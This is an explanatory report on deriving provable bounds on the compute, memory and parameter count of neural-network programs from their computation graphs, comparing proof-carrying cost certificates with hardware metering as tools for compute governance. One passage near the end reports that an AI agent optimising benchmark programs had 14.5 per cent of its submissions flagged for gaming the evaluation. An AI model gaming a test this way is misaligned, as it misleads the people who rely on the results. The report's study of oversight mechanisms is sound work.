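# Static bounds on compute, memory and model size from tensor computation graphs

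## Tensor computation graphs and the three quantities to be bounded

A tensor computation graph records the array operations in a numerical program and which operations use the outputs of which others. Software for training and running neural networks routinely builds such graphs because a compiler with the whole graph can reorder operations, merge some of them and spread them over many chips. Neural networks do most of their computation in a few kinds of operation, and the sizes of the arrays determine how much arithmetic and memory these operations need. Someone with the graph may therefore be able to calculate, without running the program, how much arithmetic it will do, how much memory it will use at its peak and how many learned values the model contains. A limit calculated this way is called a static bound.

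Regulators and chip designers have reasons to want such numbers early. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) treat the amount of arithmetic used for a model as a proxy for its capabilities, a proxy that European and American rules had already adopted. They describe a scheme in which a developer declares the graph in advance and a security processor attached to the AI chip checks the whole workload before it begins. *Enabling Cross-Domain Communication* (2021) explains that chip architects use a formal description of the workload to decide how large to make the memories and how much bandwidth to provide between them and the computing blocks.

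### Tensors, operators and the graph

In this field, a tensor is an array of numbers of a single type. Its shape lists the size of each dimension. A row of 1,000 numbers has shape (1000), a table with 3 rows and 4 columns has shape (3, 4), and a batch of colour photographs needs four dimensions, for the photograph, colour channel, height and width. The element type determines how many bytes each number takes, commonly four or two. The shape and element type therefore determine the tensor's size in bytes, regardless of its values.

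An operator takes tensors as input and produces tensors as output. Examples include matrix multiplication, addition, the exponential function and the reshaping of an array. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015), which introduced Google's machine-learning library of that name, distinguishes an operation, an abstract computation such as "matrix multiply", from a kernel, the code that carries it out on a particular type of device. The graph contains only operations, and each can have several kernels, which is one reason why the arithmetic counted from a graph can differ from the arithmetic done on a chip.

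Each operation is a node of the graph, and each tensor that passes from one operation to another is an edge. *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation*, a page from the manual for JAX, another Google library, has an example with two nodes, for the formula 2x + y. The "multiply" node takes the constant 2 and x as inputs and outputs c. The "add" node takes c and y and outputs the result, d. Since c is an input to the addition, the multiplication has to happen first. With single numbers for x and y, the compiler behind JAX reports 2 arithmetic operations. If x and y were rows of 1,000 numbers, each node would perform 1,000 arithmetic operations, for a total of 2,000.

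### How a framework obtains the graph

Programmers usually write Python code, and the framework extracts the graph from it, usually by tracing. JAX's *Tracing* describes how the library calls the programmer's function with stand-ins for the real arrays. A stand-in carries a shape and an element type but no values, and the library records each operation that the function applies to it. The library can then reuse the recorded sequence for any input of the same shape and type. Because stand-ins carry no values, JAX cannot trace through an ordinary "if" whose outcome depends on a value in the array, and it raises an error there.

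PyTorch's *torch.export* (2025) captures a complete graph of the tensor computation ahead of time, or fails with an error if it cannot trace some of the code. The output contains much of what a cost analysis needs. Each node has the shape and type of the tensor it produces, and a signature attached to the graph lists which inputs are parameters, the values the model has learned. By default, the tool also fixes every input dimension at its size in the sample input, so the exported program accepts an input of a different shape only if the programmer has declared the dimensions that differ as variable.

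These graphs are small compared with what they describe. *Forge-UGC* (2026), which presents a compiler built on PyTorch, reports that capturing the graph of GPT-2, a language model with 125 million parameters, took 773.5 milliseconds and produced 403 nodes. Adding up a cost for every node is trivial at that size. The compiler's optimisation passes then cut the graph to 333 nodes, mostly by fusing the separate steps of each attention calculation into one. The graph someone inspects may therefore differ from the one that runs, so anyone who states a bound has to specify which version it covers.

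### What a training step adds

A graph exported from a model often covers only the forward pass, which computes a prediction from an input. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how the model's error would change with each parameter (the gradient), and a weight update, in which an optimiser uses those gradients to adjust the parameters (*MONET*, 2026).

Both additions are themselves tensor operations and can go into the same graph. Abadi and colleagues explain that TensorFlow finds the path from a parameter to the error, then traces it backward, adding a node for each operation along the way. Each new node uses the chain rule to compute that operation's share of the gradient. Its inputs are the gradients computed so far and, where the rule needs them, the inputs and outputs of the original forward operation. Storing these forward values takes up the extra memory in training. During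 inference, a layer's output can usually be discarded once the next few operations have used it, but *MONET* notes that in training most of these intermediate results (activations) must stay in memory until the backward pass reaches them.

The simplest update rule is stochastic gradient descent, which the later paper *TensorFlow* (2016) writes as

W′ = W − α × ∂L/∂W

where W is a parameter, L the error and α a small step size. That is one multiplication and one subtraction per parameter. Adam, a more elaborate optimiser, keeps running averages for every parameter and so adds stored values as well as arithmetic; JAX's *The Training Cookbook* accordingly counts the optimiser's state, alongside the parameters, as part of the state of training. Some systems compile the entire step as one static object. In *Meganeura* (2026), a single session contains the forward pass, the gradients and an update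 by gradient descent or Adam, and fixes the order of operations and the ownership of memory buffers when the session is built. PyTorch's *functorch.compile.aot_function* goes part of the way, tracing the forward and backward passes ahead of time into a joint graph.

A training run consists of many steps. Abadi and colleagues describe programs that set up a graph once and then execute it thousands or millions of times. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, multiplies the operations in one forward and backward pass by the number of passes. An ordinary Python loop outside the graph often sets that number, so a bound on the whole run also needs a limit on the loop.

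### Counting arithmetic

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A graph's FLOP count is the sum of the FLOP counts of its operators. FLOP/s, or FLOPs per second, measures how fast hardware runs, not how many FLOPs a program requires. An NVIDIA A100 chip can reach 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to a calculation in course notes from the University of Washington.

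Matrix multiplication dominates the count in most large models, and its cost has a short derivation. Let A have M rows and K columns, and let B have K rows and N columns. The product has M × N entries. To get one entry, take a row of A and a column of B, multiply them element by element, and add up the K products. NVIDIA counts this as K fused multiply-adds, a fused multiply-add being a single instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. There are M × N entries and two operations in each multiply-add, so

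FLOPs = 2 × M × N × K

This count is slightly high. Adding K products takes K − 1 additions, so the factor should technically be 2K − 1, according to a comment in the source code of PyTorch's counter. The factor 2K is exact if the running total starts from zero, as in the Washington notes, or from an existing value to which the products are added, as in UT Austin's *Unit 1.5.3 Counting flops*. The difference is negligible when K is in the thousands.

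The disagreement over how to count a fused multiply-add matters far more. Hardware executes it as one instruction, and some tools count it as one operation. Flopscope's *FLOP Counting Model*, the documentation of a tool that counts numerical programs' FLOPs against a budget, gives the same matrix product as M × K × N, half the usual figure. fvcore, a library with a counter for PyTorch models, uses the same convention, with the warning that "Flop is not a well-defined concept." Aidge's *Static analysis* reports multiply-accumulate operations rather than FLOPs for each operator, without running the model. In a developers' forum thread, *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, a reader noticed that the counter under discussion seemed to report multiply-accumulates as FLOPs, and that doubling its output made it match the counter in XLA, Google's compiler. The same program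 could therefore pass a limit under one convention and exceed it under the other. From here on, a multiply followed by an add counts as two operations.

Other operators pose smaller problems of the same kind. According to Flopscope's documentation, the exponential function takes roughly 14 floating-point instructions per element because a processor approximates it with a polynomial. After calibration, the tool gives it a weight of 16 per element, compared with 1 for an addition. Counting the exponential as one operation is not exactly wrong, but it measures something other than floating-point instructions. In the small JAX example, x and y are integers, but the compiler still lists the two operations under "flops".

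### Peak memory and parameter count

Peak memory is the largest amount of device memory that a program occupies at any moment. PyTorch's *torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated* measures a version of this as the program runs, reporting the maximum memory in bytes that tensors have occupied on a GPU since the program began. Calculating the peak beforehand requires more than the tensor sizes, because it also depends on when memory is freed or reused. In the earlier example of 2x + y, with rows of 1,000 four-byte numbers, each of x, y, c and d fills 4,000 bytes. If all four stay in memory, the peak is 16,000 bytes. If the program frees x after the multiplication, the peak is 12,000, and if c overwrites x and d then overwrites c, it is 8,000. All three programs have the same graph. In larger graphs the order of execution also matters, because many nodes are ready to run at the same time. Abadi and colleagues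 leave that order unspecified in the basic design, but mention that TensorFlow sometimes reduces peak memory by adding edges that carry no data and only make one node wait for another.

The parameter count is the number of learned values in the model, whether or not each is used for a given input. It equals the sum of the sizes of all tensors marked as parameters, where a tensor's size is the product of its dimensions. In the small graph, the count is 1,000 if y is learned and zero otherwise. The main mistake to avoid is double counting, since a total built up operator by operator will include a table twice if two operators use it.

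### An example transformer

A single model can test these definitions and the harder cases. It is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, represents each token as a row of numbers, and passes the rows through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The example model is dense, meaning every layer uses all its parameters on every token. It has 32 layers, rows of 4,096 numbers (the width), a feed-forward part that expands each row to 16,384 numbers and shrinks it again, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and sequences of 4,096 tokens. Its vocabulary table is tied, so the same table turns tokens into rows at the start and rows into scores for the next token at the end.

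Attention uses four square matrices per layer, one each for the queries, keys, values and output. The feed-forward part uses two matrices, one to expand its input and one to shrink the result.

| Part | Shape of each matrix | Matrices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4 | 67,108,864 |
| Feed-forward, one layer | 4,096 × 16,384 | 2 | 134,217,728 |
| One whole layer | | 6 | 201,326,592 |
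| All 32 layers | | 192 | 6,442,450,944 |
| Vocabulary table | 32,000 × 4,096 | 1 | 131,072,000 |
| Model | | 193 | 6,573,522,944 |

The layers have about 6.44 billion parameters, and the whole model has about 6.57 billion. The count does not depend on sequence length, assuming the model computes word-order information from a formula instead of learning it. The table omits biases (constants added after a matrix multiplication) and the scaling values in the normalisation steps between layers. A full set of both would add about 1.7 million parameters, or 0.03 per cent of the total.

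The 2MNK rule applies to these matrices. When one sequence passes through the first feed-forward matrix of a layer, M is 4,096 tokens, K is the width of 4,096 and N is 16,384. The multiplication takes about 550 billion FLOPs. The count would be 275 billion under Flopscope's convention.

### Exact counts, bounds and estimates

An analysis like this can produce four kinds of number, which people often report in the same words. Let C(x) be the amount of a resource that a program uses when run on an input x, and suppose the program accepts only a stated set of inputs.

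- An exact count equals C(x). If the graph has fixed shapes and no branches, the number of operations is the same for every input.
- A sound upper bound is a number U such that C(x) ≤ U for every permitted input.
- A lower bound is a number L such that C(x) ≥ L for every permitted input.
- An estimate is a number that usually lies near C(x), with no promise about which side.

The textbook method for computing the feed-forward product uses 2K − 1 operations per entry, for an exact count of 549.69 billion. The usual formula gives 549.76 billion, which is a sound upper bound for that method and about 0.01 per cent too high. The number of fused multiply-adds, if mistaken for a FLOP count, would be a loose lower bound. At two bytes each, the example's parameters take up 13.1 gigabytes. If one device holds all of them at once, its peak memory use is at least that much, even without counting activations.

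Showing compliance with a rule of the form "no more than X" requires a sound upper bound U that is no greater than X. A lower bound L can only prove a breach, which it does when L is above X. If X falls between L and U, the analysis has not settled whether the rule is met, and someone must either find a tighter bound or measure the quantity. Suppose a rule allowed 6.574 billion parameters. The table's total of 6.5735 billion is under that limit, but it leaves out the biases and normalisation values, so it is only a lower bound on the full model. With a full set of both, the model has 6.5752 billion parameters and breaks the rule. A sound upper bound can also be too loose to be useful. "Fewer than 10^40 FLOPs" is true of every program anyone will run this century, but it can't show that a program meets a regulator's lower limit.

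An estimate below X does not by itself prove that the true value is below X. But an estimate with a guaranteed limit on its error can be turned into an upper bound. For example, if the true value never exceeds the estimate E by more than 5 per cent, 1.05 × E is a sound upper bound. Most existing tools offer no such guarantee. The JAX documentation describes the results of its compiler's cost and memory analyses as estimates, and warns that they may change between versions or even between calls. PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* applies fixed formulas to shapes, and it counts zero for an ordinary operator that has no formula and does not break down into operators that have one, which lowers the total. Its attention formula can raise the total because, according to the source code, it makes no allowance for causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens and a kernel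 can skip nearly half the work. Because there are errors in both directions, the total is neither an upper nor a lower bound, though it may be a very good estimate for a standard transformer.

Even a sound bound computed from a graph holds only for that graph. PyTorch describes its exported graph as a sound representation of the original program, but this concerns how faithfully the program was captured, not what someone later runs on the chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore pair the advance declaration with a check, during execution, that the work done matches the work declared.

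## The case for proving a bound before the program runs

If someone can prove before a training program starts that it will stay under a limit, nobody has to track its usage during the run or halt it partway. Halting a program wastes what it has already computed, and its owner has to recover what they can. Anyone can check the proof before the run without trusting the person or software that wrote it. For the simplest tensor programs, which have fixed shapes and no loops, the proof is also short.

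### Chips that run only proven code

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed AI chips that run only programs with a proof that they meet the chip's specification. They call such programs proof-carrying code, meaning software that contains, or can produce on demand, a formal proof that running it will satisfy stated rules. Society would agree on the rules, as it does on safety standards for new drugs, and makers of powerful hardware would have to build in the enforcement. Tegmark and Omohundro place AI chips early on their list of things to secure, after nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, because control over the chips could limit how fast frontier AI advances.

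Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, so finding one can be very hard. A checker for Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. A proof that passes the checker can be trusted however clever or untrustworthy its author is, so they would let an AI system write the program and the proof, but not the checker. They regard other kinds of assurance as weaker against an adversary, who can manufacture evidence but cannot prove a false theorem. They add that a computer has finitely many states, so a safety property with no proof must have a violation that someone could find. Such a proof might still be far too long for anyone to write down, but this is not a problem for a fixed tensor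 graph.

Rules about behaviour are the hard part of the proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro put off specifying requirements such as not driving humanity extinct, and they expect that powerful proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. A limit on arithmetic avoids both difficulties. "At most 10^24 FLOPs" is already a precise specification, and the number of operations in a matrix multiplication depends on the matrices' shapes, not their learned values.

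Petrie and Aarne propose a narrower, more concrete version of the idea, which they call static declaration. The developer declares the graph in advance, describing both data transfers and calculations as basic operations on blocks of memory. These operations could come from a predefined library that specifies the dimensions and number format of each operation's inputs and outputs. The library could be fairly small because AI chips are specialised. Google's chips, for example, mainly support tensor operations, ordinary arithmetic and a few functions such as the exponential. PyTorch and NVIDIA's CUDA software already support static graphs, which engineers could adapt. A stricter variant would let developers use the hardware only through a framework that accepts only static declarations, which would rule out loops that depend on data.

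That strictness limits where static declaration can be used. Petrie and Aarne consider it suitable for work such as running a fixed number of inference steps with a dense network, but not for models whose active parts are determined as they run. For the main research effort, they recommend dynamic declaration, in which the developer declares each operation as it happens.

### The proof for a fixed graph

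In a graph with fixed input shapes and no loops or branches, no operation depends on its own output, so we can list the operations in an order v₁, v₂, …, vₙ in which each comes after every operation whose output it uses.

For each operator, the proof needs a shape rule and a FLOP formula. The shape rule computes the output shape from the input shapes. For matrix multiplication, it turns (M, K) and (K, N) into (M, N), and reports an error if the inner dimensions differ. The FLOP formula uses the same input shapes. It gives 2MNK FLOPs for a matrix multiplication and one FLOP per element for an addition.

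We prove by induction on k that after the first k operations, every tensor produced has the shape that the rules predict, and the FLOPs done so far equal c(v₁) + … + c(vₖ), where c(vᵢ) is the FLOP count in the table for operation vᵢ.

- When k = 0, nothing has run. The inputs have their declared shapes, and the sum is zero.
- Suppose the claim holds for k. Each input to the next operation is either an input to the program or the output of an earlier operation, so its shape is known. The shape rule then gives the shape of the new output, and the table gives the operation's cost. Adding that cost to the sum makes the claim true for k + 1.

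When k reaches n, the claim covers the whole program:

C = c(v₁) + c(v₂) + … + c(vₙ)

The total compute is the same for every valid order of operations, even if the chip runs several at once, because the same amounts are added. If some entries in the table are upper limits rather than exact amounts, the total is a sound upper bound. This helps with operators such as the exponential, whose compute varies with how a chip approximates it. The parameter count follows from the declared input shapes, but peak memory depends on the order, so calculating it requires more information than the graph contains.

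If a training program fixes the number of steps at T, and each step uses C units of compute, the run uses T × C. If the number of steps depends on the data, someone has to find an upper limit on it first, and no method can do that for every program.

### What a cost certificate would contain

For a program of this kind, a cost certificate could be a short file with the following contents:

- the graph, with a cryptographic fingerprint to identify the exact version;
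- the shape and number format of each input, and a note of which inputs are parameters;
- the shape of each intermediate tensor and the cost of each operation;
- the number of times that the step runs;
- the version of the cost table, including whether a multiply followed by an add counts as one operation or two;
- the claimed total and the limit it has to meet.

The checker goes through the operations once, in order. For each, it confirms that the inputs have already appeared, applies the shape rule, looks up the compute required and adds it to a running total. It rejects the certificate if a stated shape or compute figure is wrong, or if the final total is over the limit. It also has to reject any operator missing from the table, or a developer could hide work in an unusual one. For the 403-node graph of GPT-2 described earlier, the check takes 403 short steps.

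In this simple case, the checker could work out all the shapes and costs itself, so the certificate saves it very little work. A certificate is more useful when a program has loops or variable shapes, because a bound may then take ingenuity to find but not to check.

A proof narrows what people have to trust to a few things that many people can inspect, and these do not include the developer or the tool that produced the certificate. The table of how much arithmetic each operation takes must be right. If it listed matrix multiplication at MNK instead of 2MNK, every certificate would pass the check with a total about half as large as it should be. An error in a shape rule is worse in one respect, because it carries over to every later operation that uses the result. The checker must also be free of bugs that make it accept false certificates. Finally, the hardware must run the declared graph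 and nothing else. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the security processor check this by recomputing a random portion of each result and comparing it with what the chip returned. Even then, the chip may do a different amount of arithmetic from the amount in the table, and that difference has to be measured.

### Counting a training step

The example transformer used to illustrate the sum has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 6,573,522,944 parameters in its matrices, and it processes sequences of 4,096 tokens.

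Multiplying M tokens by a matrix with K × N parameters takes 2MNK FLOPs, so each parameter accounts for two FLOPs per token. The vocabulary table adds arithmetic only at the output, where the program multiplies each token's vector by the whole table. At the input, the program just looks up one of the table's rows for each token.

Attention also multiplies tensors that are not parameters. In each layer, the program compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens in the sequence. Each comparison multiplies two rows of 4,096 numbers element by element and adds up the products, which takes 2 × width FLOPs. Dividing the rows among several attention heads, which each handle a slice of the width, leaves this total unchanged. The program then takes a weighted sum of the value rows, at the same cost again. The total per token and layer is therefore

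4 × sequence length × width = 4 × 4,096 × 4,096 = 67,108,864 FLOPs

or about 2.15 billion over the 32 layers.

The backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass. Suppose the forward pass computed C = AB, and let dC be the gradient of the error with respect to C. The backward pass needs the gradients for both inputs:

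dA = dC × Bᵀ and dB = Aᵀ × dC

where ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places. Both products involve the same three dimensions as the original, so each takes 2MNK FLOPs.

| Part | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|
| Matrices in the 32 layers | 12,884,901,888 |
| Vocabulary table, at the output | 262,144,000 |
| Attention scores and weighted sums | 2,147,483,648 |
| Forward pass | 15,294,529,536 |
| Backward pass | 30,589,059,072 |
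| Both passes | 45,883,588,608 |

Training therefore takes about 46 billion FLOPs per token, or 188 trillion per sequence. This assumes that the program compares every token with all 4,096 tokens in the sequence. Under causal attention, a program that skips the comparisons with later tokens saves about 3.2 billion FLOPs per token, or 7 per cent.

The figure of 46 billion counts only matrix multiplication, so it is not yet a sound bound on the step. The rest is work on individual elements, such as turning attention scores into weights, applying the feed-forward part's activation function and normalising the rows. With 32 attention heads, the forward pass does this work on about 5.5 million elements per token, three quarters of them attention scores. Allowing 100 FLOPs per element is generous even for both passes together, and adds less than 0.6 billion. The bound for the two passes is then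 46.5 billion FLOPs per token, about 1 per cent above the count for matrix multiplication alone.

The optimiser runs once per step, regardless of how many tokens the step contains. Even at 30 FLOPs per parameter, which is more than enough for Adam, an update takes 197 billion FLOPs, about as much as processing four tokens. For a run with a fixed number of steps, a million tokens per step and a trillion tokens in total, a certificate could therefore bound the compute at 4.7 × 10^22 FLOPs.

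### Programs with proofs of their cost

Computer scientists worked on certificates like this long before anyone wanted them for AI. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes an operating system that has to run untrusted code in its kernel. The system publishes a safety policy, the code's supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it, and the system checks the proof before running the code. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* emphasises that the check is quick and needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority. *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula and Lee, 1998) lists limits on resource use among the properties that such proofs could cover.

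The Mobile Resource Guarantees project at the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere built on this for small devices that download programs. Aspinall and MacKenzie, in *Mobile Resource Guarantees and Policies*, separate what the supplier proves from what the device allows. The supplier provides a "guaranteed policy", which is a bound expressed as a function of input sizes, along with its proof. The device has a "target policy", a constant limit together with constraints on the inputs. For the matrix arithmetic of the example transformer on one sequence of n tokens, the guaranteed policy could be

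F(n) = 3n × (13,147,045,888 + 524,288 × n)

A device might allow 2 × 10^14 FLOPs for sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. Because F increases with n, the device only has to check the longest sequence, and F(4,096) is 1.88 × 10^14.

*Proof-carrying Bytecode* (Gilmore and Prowse, 2005) describes how the project did this for compiled Java programs. Each program came with a script of formal proofs, which the recipient could check with the proof checker Isabelle after the download. Aspinall, Maier and Stark point out that once a program has a static proof that it is safe, the system can remove the code that tracks its resource use at run time.

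Few developers would write such proofs by hand, so much of the later research aims to produce them automatically with type systems. An ordinary type records what kind of value an expression produces. A resource type also records a limit on the resources needed to compute that value, so checking the types proves the limit. In *Resource Bound Certification*, Crary and Weirich (2000) presented a decidable resource type system, meaning that its checker always reaches an answer. Unlike earlier systems, theirs let the running time of a subroutine vary with its arguments. They also provided a compiler that automatically turned source code into certified programs.

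#### A small derivation with credits

Automatic amortised resource analysis assigns imaginary credits to data structures, and the program uses up these credits as it runs. If the types guarantee that the program can never run out, the initial number of credits is an upper bound on the program's resource use.

*Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (Chu, Guo and Hoffmann, 2026) gives the example of a function that computes the squared distance between two vectors stored as lists. The function takes one number from each list, squares the difference, and calls itself on the rest of both lists. Suppose each recursive call uses one credit. Let each element of the first list hold q₁ credits and each element of the second hold q₂. The function also receives p credits at the start and returns p′ at the end.

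- While both lists have elements left, the function removes one from each. This frees q₁ + q₂ credits, and the call costs one. The remaining lists hold as many credits per element as before, so the function can carry on in the same way if q₁ + q₂ ≥ 1.
- When a list runs out, the function spends nothing more. It can return p′ credits if p ≥ p′.

Any values of q₁ and q₂ that satisfy the two inequalities give a valid bound. The bound is the length of the first list if q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 0, the length of the second if q₁ = 0 and q₂ = 1, and the average of the two if both are a half. For vectors of 3 and 5 numbers, these bounds are 3, 5 and 4, and the true number of calls is 3. A linear-programming solver, which finds the best solution to a set of such inequalities, picks the values that suit the larger program in which the function appears. To count FLOPs instead of calls, the analysis would use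 three credits for each pair of numbers, one each for a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition. The first inequality would then become q₁ + q₂ ≥ 3.

The completed set of types serves as the certificate, since a checker only has to confirm that the numbers satisfy the inequalities. The method also works for programs that are harder to analyse by eye. In *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with Regular Recursive Types*, Grosen, Kahn and Hoffmann (2023) analyse a program that filters a list and then sorts the n items it keeps. Their analysis finds the exact worst case, n² + n new list cells. Chu and colleagues extended the method to programs that jump out of a function when an error occurs and handle the error elsewhere. Existing techniques could not analyse 14 of their 20 test programs.

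*Verifying and Synthesizing Constant-Resource Implementations with Types* (Ngo, Dehesa-Azuara and colleagues, 2018) showed that small changes to the rules for credits produce different guarantees. If a program may throw away unused credits, the starting stock is an upper bound on its resource use. If it must spend every credit and can never run short, the stock is the exact amount. If it must spend every credit but may run short, the stock is a lower bound. Ngo and colleagues call a program "constant resource" if it uses the same amount for all inputs of the same size, as a tensor graph with fixed shapes does. They were interested in security, because a password check that stops at the first wrong character takes longer when more of the leading characters are correct, so an attacker who times it can work out the password piece by piece.

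Ngo and colleagues also checked their proofs that the rules are sound mechanically, using the proof assistant Agda. The guarantee still depends on a table of the resources each language construct uses. They warn that a program whose resource use is constant according to the table may not have constant resource use as machine code.

#### Checking a bound against a budget

A recent type system comes close to the wording of a legal limit. Mannucci and Thuro (2025), in *Resource-Bounded Type Theory*, write their basic statement as

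Γ ⊢ᵣ; ᵦ t : A

Here Γ lists the types of the available variables, t is the program and A is its type. The first subscript, r, is the budget, and the second, b, is a bound on the program's cost. The rules compute b from the bounds for the program's parts. For a pair of expressions, they add the two bounds. For an "if", they add the bound for the condition, the larger of the bounds for the two branches and a fixed amount. If the bounds are 2 for the condition and 10 and 30 for the branches, and the fixed amount is 1, the total is 2 + 30 + 1 = 33. The program is acceptable if b ≤ r. By the main theorem, the actual cost k then satisfies k ≤ b ≤ r.

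The theorem covers only programs without recursion. Mannucci and Thuro handle recursion case by case, with a separate proof of each bound. Even without recursion, the theorem fails for some programs that pass functions as arguments. Suppose we want to bound the number of function calls, and let g be a function whose body makes one further call. A program passes g to a function that applies its argument twice. The run makes five calls: one to the outer function, two to g, and one inside g each time. The rules count the call inside g only once, so they give a bound of 4. The mistake does not affect tensor graphs, because their operators pass only arrays to one another. But it is a good reason to have a machine check the proof, and Mannucci and Thuro had not finished formalising their theorems in Lean, a proof assistant, when they published.

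### How far automation reaches in 2026

The most complete tool for real AI code is NVIDIA's *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026), which derives operation counts and minimum run times directly from PyTorch and JAX source code.

1. A language model translates the source into a restricted language in which each basic computation is a nest of loops. The loops have fixed lengths and contain no branches that depend on data. The tool runs the original and the translation and compares their outputs. If these differ, it sends the model diagnostic information and asks for a correction.
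2. A conventional compiler turns the loops into a graph of "einsums", a notation that names the dimensions of each input and output. Matrix multiplication on a batch is BMK, KN → BMN, where K disappears because the operation sums over it. The number of multiply-adds is the product of all the named dimensions, here B × M × K × N.
3. The tool divides the FLOPs by the chip's peak rate, and the bytes that have to move by its memory bandwidth. The larger result is the minimum run time.

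The worked example has two sets of 128 rows, with 256 numbers in each row. The program multiplies the rows by a 256 × 512 matrix, adds a bias, and multiplies the result by a 512 × 64 matrix. The two products take 33,554,432 and 8,388,608 multiply-adds, for a total of 83.9 million FLOPs, counting each multiply-add as two. On an NVIDIA H100, the minimum time is 1.00 microseconds if the intermediate result is written to main memory and read back, and 0.82 microseconds if it stays on the chip.

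Huang and colleagues tested the tool on 270 problems from KernelBench, a set of PyTorch programs ranging from single operators to full models, and it analysed all of them. The counter fvcore gave usable results for 202, returned zero for 46 and failed on 22. A language model asked directly for the answer was right 83 per cent of the time overall, but only 38 per cent of the time on sections of models. Of its 46 errors, 20 were off by more than a factor of 10. The tool also handled eight JAX programs. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), by Lin, Modi and colleagues, is a benchmark that uses the tool to set its targets, and 46 of its 235 problems are backward passes. Automatic counting has therefore been applied to components of training, but not to a complete training run.

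These results are not proofs, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong translation can pass if it happens to give the right outputs on the sampled inputs. A more basic problem for capping arithmetic is that two programs can produce the same outputs using very different numbers of FLOPs. In the example above, multiplying the two matrices together first and then applying the result to the rows would give the same output, apart from rounding, but would reduce the work from 83.9 million FLOPs to about 25 million. If the language model rearranged the program in this way, the comparison would not catch it, and the count would be too low by a factor of more than three. The gap can be larger in real models. For a chain of four tensors in the attention mechanism of DeepSeek, a Chinese family of language models, the least efficient order of multiplication takes 22 times as many FLOPs as the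 most efficient.

The fact that no measured run has beaten its calculated minimum time is also weak evidence that the calculation counts all the arithmetic. That test could reveal an overestimate, because a real run might then finish sooner than the calculated minimum. An underestimate would lower the minimum and so make it harder to detect the error this way, yet underestimates are what would let a program get past a legal limit. Some people who write programs will look for ways to cause them. When Lin and colleagues had an AI agent optimise programs for their benchmark, they flagged 14.5 per cent of its submissions for gaming the evaluation.

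As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a machine-checked bound on the arithmetic or memory of a real training program. The nearest precedent for memory is from conventional software. *Execution Time Program Verification With Tight Bounds* (Silva, Barbosa and Florido, 2022) describes a 2014 system by Carbonneaux and others that verifies how much stack space a compiled C program needs, using the proof assistant Coq to check the work. The stack holds the data of functions still in progress, and it is much simpler than the memory of an AI chip. The 2022 paper also presents its own system, which can prove exact running times, but only if loops have a known limit and both branches of each "if" take the same time. A dense transformer with fixed shapes meets both conditions.

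*TorchLean* (2026) formalises neural networks in Lean, and a proof about cost could build on it. The proof for a dense transformer would need a shape rule and a cost entry for each operator the model uses, including those in the backward pass and the optimiser. Someone would then have to prove once, in Lean or a similar system, that the checker applies these rules correctly. This work is modest by the standards of formal verification, but connecting the certified graph to the code that a compiler sends to the chip is a much larger project.

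## The case for metering the work and stopping at a limit

A meter can cap how much arithmetic a program does without anyone having to predict the amount. A counter adds up the operations as they run, and the program stops when the next one would take the total over the limit. Nobody has to find a limit on the program's loops or connect a certified graph to the code on the chip, because the meter counts whatever code the chip runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes building a cap into AI hardware that automatically halts a training run when it is about to exceed its authorised compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such proposals, describes counting FLOPs on the chip as the most technically ambitious way to monitor AI hardware. But this kind of metering is routine in conventional software.

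### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum is a network of computers that run small programs, known as smart contracts, for anyone who pays. A contract with an endless loop could tie up the whole network, and no general method can detect every such loop beforehand. Ethereum therefore gives each instruction a price in a unit called gas. Its documentation page *Gas and fees* illustrates this with a contract that stores the number 42:

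1. The sender sets a gas limit, here 50,000, and reserves that amount before any code runs.
2. The transaction pays a base charge of 21,000 gas.
3. Each instruction draws its price from the gas that remains. Placing a number in short-term working memory costs 3 gas, while writing it to a new slot in permanent storage costs 22,100.
4. The program finishes after using about 43,100 gas, and the sender gets the other 6,900 back.

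With a limit of 43,000, the program would reach the storage instruction with just under 22,000 gas left, too little to execute it. The network would undo the program's changes but keep all 43,000 gas for the work it had done. If the limit is below the base charge, the network rejects the transaction without running it, and the sender loses nothing.

Gas also limits the work in each block, the batch of transactions that the network processes together. People who run the network's computers can therefore plan for the maximum work in a block without analysing any contracts. The documentation uses a block limit of 60 million gas in its examples.

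The people who send transactions are less well protected, since they pay even when a program runs out of gas halfway. *Running on Fumes* (2018) presents GASTAP, a tool that analyses a contract and infers an upper bound on the gas each of its public functions can use. Static bounds like these are useful even with a meter. If a bound is wrong, a user may lose a fee, but the network still stops the program at the limit.

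### Linux rejects programs it cannot bound

The designers of eBPF made the opposite choice. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for example to filter network traffic. The kernel runs these programs in the middle of urgent work, so one that runs too long can freeze the machine. The original design therefore limited the number of instructions in a program and banned loops, as the Linux news site LWN explained in 2025. Without loops, a program can't return to an instruction it has already passed, so its length limits its running time.

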